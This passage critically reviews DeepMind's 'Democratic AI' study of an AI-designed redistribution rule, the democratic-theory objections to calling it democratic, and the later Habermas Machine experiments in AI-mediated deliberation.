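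The researchers then tested the result on 236 groups of people and report that it produced higher average returns than the rival rules. The human evidence is weak, however, because they removed 39% of responses. These were random moves that replaced participants who had dropped out, so many of the remaining players had been reacting partly to noise. The objective also brings back the choice that Democratic AI was meant to avoid. The researchers decided to maximise the average return, which is the same whether one player or all four receive the gains.

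The 2025 common-pool study went furthest in linking one round to the next, since its designer could remember earlier rounds and had to manage a resource that shrinks and recovers. Koster and colleagues say that success in this stylised game doesn't guarantee that similar principles would hold in more natural settings. None of the three follow-ups asked people to vote on a rule whose main costs arrive after the vote, so they didn't test Clifford's objection in the case where it matters most. For real-world trials, Koster and colleagues suggest settings where experimenting is safe, such as auctions, recommendation algorithms and amusement park queues.

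## Transparency and the claim to be democratic

Governments normally publish their rules, so people can look up what they will have to pay. A neural network can produce a rule too complicated for anybody to write down. To avoid this, Köster and colleagues limited what their designer could do. But they did not tell the players how either referee worked or which one was an AI.

### A rule that fits on a chart

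HCRM has no memory of earlier rounds, and its only inputs are 12 numbers from the current round, three for each player, so it can't punish a player for earlier free riding or reward one for improving. It also treats all four player positions alike.

These limits make the rule easier to display. Because it stays the same from round to round, Koster and colleagues can draw it as one surface for each set of endowments. One axis shows the share of their endowment the head player contributes, the other shows the tail players' average share, and the colour shows how much of the fund goes to the head player. They write that HCRM can be "transparently described in just two dimensions".

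That description is incomplete. Four players make four separate contributions, and Koster and colleagues explain in the preprint that they averaged the tail players' contributions to get down to two dimensions. For the three rival rules, averaging loses nothing about the head player's share of the fund. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, for example, that share is

h / (h + 3t),

where h is the fraction of endowment the head player contributes and t is the tail players' average fraction.

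Under HCRM, the head player's share may depend on more than the tail players' average contribution. Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4, and the head player contributes 5 coins. The tail players might contribute 2 coins each, or one might contribute 4 and the other two 1 each. Either way, they contribute an average of 50% of their endowments, and the liberal egalitarian rule gives the head player a quarter of the fund. In the second case, HCRM would probably pay very little to the two who contributed 1 coin, leaving more for the head player and the tail player who contributed 4. The chart can't show how much of that extra money the head player gets, because both cases fall on the same point. The authors don't report how much detail the averaging hides.

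They also changed how they described the rule's complexity, from "similar" to that of the human theories of fairness in the preprint to "greater" in the published paper. There they also said the rule could still be put into words.

The published wording is more accurate, because HCRM can't always give almost nothing back to people who contribute less than about half their coins, as the usual summary says it does. If four players have 10 coins each and all contribute 2, their 8 coins become a fund of 12.8. HCRM must pay out the whole fund and treat identical players identically, so each gets 3.2 coins, more than they put in. So how harshly HCRM treats a small contribution must depend on what the others contribute, and a full description would have to explain how.

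Köster and his colleagues also claim a privacy benefit, because the designer has no memory and so can't track a player's history. They add that its inputs concern the distribution of contributions, not individual contributions. This second claim is somewhat overstated, since the 12 inputs are individual figures without a fixed label. The other players could see everyone's contributions anyway.

It's unclear how much the lack of memory reduced HCRM's performance. In their 2025 article, Tacchetti and colleagues describe it as "curtailing the power" of the designer, and say there may be a fundamental trade-off between powerful AI systems and interpretable ones. The human referees could take earlier rounds into account and still lost to HCRM, but they had practised for an hour at most. A fairer test would compare HCRM with a version that had a memory, but the authors report no such comparison.

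### What the players knew

After voting, players said which referee would be "more transparent or predictable". They favoured HCRM over the rational mechanism and, "perhaps incongruously", as Koster and colleagues put it, over strict egalitarian sharing. Equal sharing is the simplest rule in the study, and the players had just spent ten practice rounds under it. A referee who followed it changed nothing, so the screen showed the same earnings before and after the referee acted.

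The wording of the question may explain part of this. Under equal sharing, a player's payout depends as much on each of the other three contributions as on their own, so it can be hard to predict even though the rule is obvious. Answers to this question also predicted votes, so some players may have given good ratings on every question to the referee they had just voted for. None of the seven questions asked players to describe a rule or predict a payout, so the ratings don't show that anybody understood HCRM.

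Koster and colleagues admit that if players had known which referees were human and which were AI, they "might have preferred human over agent referees simply for this reason". They add that players might instead have preferred the AI, because people often trust AI with tasks that seem too complex for humans.

The authors also concede that players might have responded differently to a verbal explanation. Earlier research, especially on risky choices, found that people sometimes behave differently when they read a description instead of learning from experience. They expect the result would depend on the wording of the description.

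Hiding the referees' identities was a sensible way to find out which payouts players preferred, because it kept their opinions of AI out of the vote. But real voters would want to know who had designed a policy and how it worked. HCRM's win over the human referees is good evidence that players liked its results, though much weaker evidence that they would agree to let an AI design the rules.

### The objection from democratic theory

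Later in 2022, Henrik Skaug Sætra, Harald Borgebund and Mark Coeckelbergh objected to the name "Democratic AI" in a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They call the method "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning". Sætra and Borgebund work at Østfold University College in Norway, and Coeckelbergh is a philosopher at the University of Vienna.

Democratic AI is one of their three examples of AI researchers using the language of democracy too loosely. The others are a project that let people help design an algorithm, and research that claimed to democratise policymaking by publishing its code. They call all this work potentially important and high quality, but think it engages only superficially with democratic theory. They worry that people who see the label will mistake part of democracy for the whole.

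Their argument draws on four thinkers. The economist Joseph Schumpeter saw democracy as a system in which leaders compete in elections for the right to govern, which gives them a reason to govern well. An algorithm that looks for the most popular policy leaves out leadership and strategic decisions. The political scientist Robert Dahl stressed the role of organised groups in making the views of different parts of the electorate heard.

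The philosopher Jürgen Habermas inspired theories of deliberative democracy, in which the better argument should win and people may change their minds through discussion. Sætra and colleagues argue that an algorithm that adds up existing preferences leaves no room for this. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe sees politics as a matter of power and conflict, in which emotion and identity can play a legitimate part. She thinks some tensions can't or shouldn't be reconciled.

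No system could fully satisfy all four models, since Habermas and Mouffe disagree about what politics is for. Sætra and colleagues ask only that anyone who talks of "democratising" something base the claim on one of these models.

Democratic AI doesn't fit any of these models of democracy well. Its players elected no leaders and formed no organisations. The published procedure gave them no way to talk to each other, so their preferences could change as they experienced a rule, but not through persuasion. Head and tail players had conflicting interests, but neither side had to argue for its position. Köster and his colleagues also use the phrase "democratic objective", which is easier to defend because it means only that votes set the target for training.

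The comment ends with a warning that citizens may lose influence to technical experts if governments and companies apply AI to political questions without enough debate. It adds that the corporations that own the data, computing power and expertise could become so powerful that "oligarchic" would describe the system better than "democratic".

DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, is one of these corporations. Ten of the Democratic AI paper's eleven authors listed it as an affiliation, although Köster and colleagues declared no competing interests in the preprint. Tacchetti and colleagues disclosed more in 2025, stating that seven of the nine authors worked for Google DeepMind and owned Google stock. There is no sign that these ties influenced HCRM, and academics from outside the company chaired the ethics committee that approved the study. The warning mainly concerns who would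 control such a system in real politics, which a laboratory game can't settle.

### Who chooses the options

Köster and colleagues had rejected "AI government" before the comment appeared, citing an earlier paper by Sætra on rule by AI. Leaving the final decision to elected representatives answers Schumpeter's objection fairly well, but it does little for organised groups or public debate.

In the preprint, Koster and colleagues list several points at which people keep control. Researchers interpret the finished rule and measure its economic effects, and human policymakers judge whether it is safe, viable, fair and effective. People also choose the rival rules that the AI has to beat.

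Choosing the options in a two-way vote is itself a form of power, because it can affect which one wins. At endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, HCRM won 56.8% of the vote against the strict egalitarian rule and 62.1% against the libertarian rule, but only 43.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. Researchers who wanted HCRM to look good in very unequal groups could have left out the liberal egalitarian rule.

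Köster and his colleagues instead looked for the strongest opponent they could find, but the players had no say in the choice. They couldn't propose a third rule, amend one of the two or reject both, and they couldn't vote out the researchers who had chosen the options. The researchers therefore had unaccountable power over the agenda, though it did little harm in a game for a few pounds. If elected politicians chose the rival rules in real policymaking, voters could hold them responsible, but the authors say only that "humans" would choose the rivals.

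The follow-up method, HCMD-zero, doesn't need rival rules in training. Tacchetti and colleagues see this as a merit because it avoids relying on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good mechanism. But it also removes one of the human controls that the preprint offered as reassurance. The authors don't discuss this conflict. Researchers using HCMD-zero would still choose the game and decide to maximise votes, so they would keep much of their influence over the result.

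### The authors' concession

In the same 2025 article, Tacchetti and colleagues cite the comment by Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh and accept much of it. They write that training AI on votes or numerical rewards offers "only a limited version of democracy", which leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They also mention fears of an "algocracy", in which machines, rather than citizens' votes, decide society's rules. But in discussing ethics, they don't address the warning about corporate power or Mouffe's view that some conflicts should remain open.

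They hope that advances in language technology will help people reach agreement by deliberating as well as by voting. Köster and three of his co-authors on the Democratic AI paper had helped to build a system for this purpose. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

### Deliberation through a machine

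The Habermas Machine works with small groups, typically of five people. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election among the drafts. The participants then rank several statements themselves, write critiques of the winner and rank revised versions. Unlike the players in Democratic AI, the participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements they were judging.

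Tessler and colleagues tested the system in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, who had received training and could earn a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the AI would outperform professional mediators.

People also changed their minds, which matters more for the objection about deliberation. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points on average. Agreement didn't change in another experiment, where people only read and rated each other's opinions. However, in an exploratory analysis, the researchers found a similar shift in rounds where a human mediator's statement had won, so the shift may be due more to mediation in general than to AI.

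The sample also improved on Democratic AI's. Most participants again came from a crowdsourcing platform, but the researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, selected to match the UK population by age, gender identity, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They found similar results there. The assembly met for three one-hour sessions, without the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually hear.

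Tessler and colleagues also measured how much weight minority opinions had in the statements, by placing each text on a scale between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching its share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The authors conclude that the system avoided a "tyranny of the majority".

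But opinions tended to move towards the majority, even though minorities got more than their share of the text. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the experiment, and the minority in 20% to 26%. The shift may be fair if the majority had better arguments, but the study didn't measure the quality of each side's arguments.

In December 2024 Sætra replied in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that people who exchange views only through a machine aren't deliberating at all. He thinks much of deliberation's democratic value comes from disagreements and emotional reactions between people, and that the study should have measured whether participants came to trust and respect each other. He fears that the system is a "consensus machine", and argues that it risks diluting the concept of deliberation much as Democratic AI diluted the concept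 of democracy.

Other critics question whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of them, including Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to aim at consensus. The paper also covers work by Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who think technological fixes of this kind take the politics out of political questions.

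In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues, again including Köster, cite Sætra's reply and concede that digital deliberation may struggle to build trust and empathy. They consider it an open empirical question whether good proposals need trust and empathy, and point out that private mediation lets people speak more freely. Many participants reported learning about other viewpoints. This partly answers Sætra, but gives little indication of whether participants respected the people who held those viewpoints.

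On consensus, the authors cite Mouffe and suggest that a group statement could record both agreement and disagreement. They also stress that the statements are proposals for people to revise or reject, not binding policies. In principle, this leaves room for conflict. But in the 2024 study, the researchers trained the system to maximise endorsement, which does little to preserve a disagreement that people would rather not see in the statement.

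The Democracy Levels framework, a set of criteria for judging democratic processes, supports a middle position. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), whose title uses "democratic AI" in a general sense, applies the framework to the Habermas Machine. It credits the repeated critiques with moving people beyond their first opinions, but calls the result "a very controlled form of deliberation" because participants can't interact directly. By the same criterion, the voters in Democratic AI deliberated less. They had 20 rounds of experience with the two referees before they voted, so their choice was not hasty, but they never had to give a reason or consider anyone else's.

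The Habermas Machine is also harder to inspect than HCRM, because its two large language models can't be plotted as a surface on a chart. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this opacity can undermine the legitimacy of its output. They suggest showing participants the system's predictions of their preferences, so that participants can correct mistakes. They also propose dividing a group of 1,000 into 100 virtual tables of ten, so that people could check the tables' statements before the system combined them. Both ideas still need testing.

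They also leave open who should train and run such a system, and whether people would take part honestly if the political stakes were real. In the 2024 experiments, the statements did not decide any policy, and nobody deliberated about a rule for sharing money that would affect their own earnings. The study therefore partly answers the objection about deliberation, but not the one about corporate power, since most of its authors also worked at Google DeepMind.
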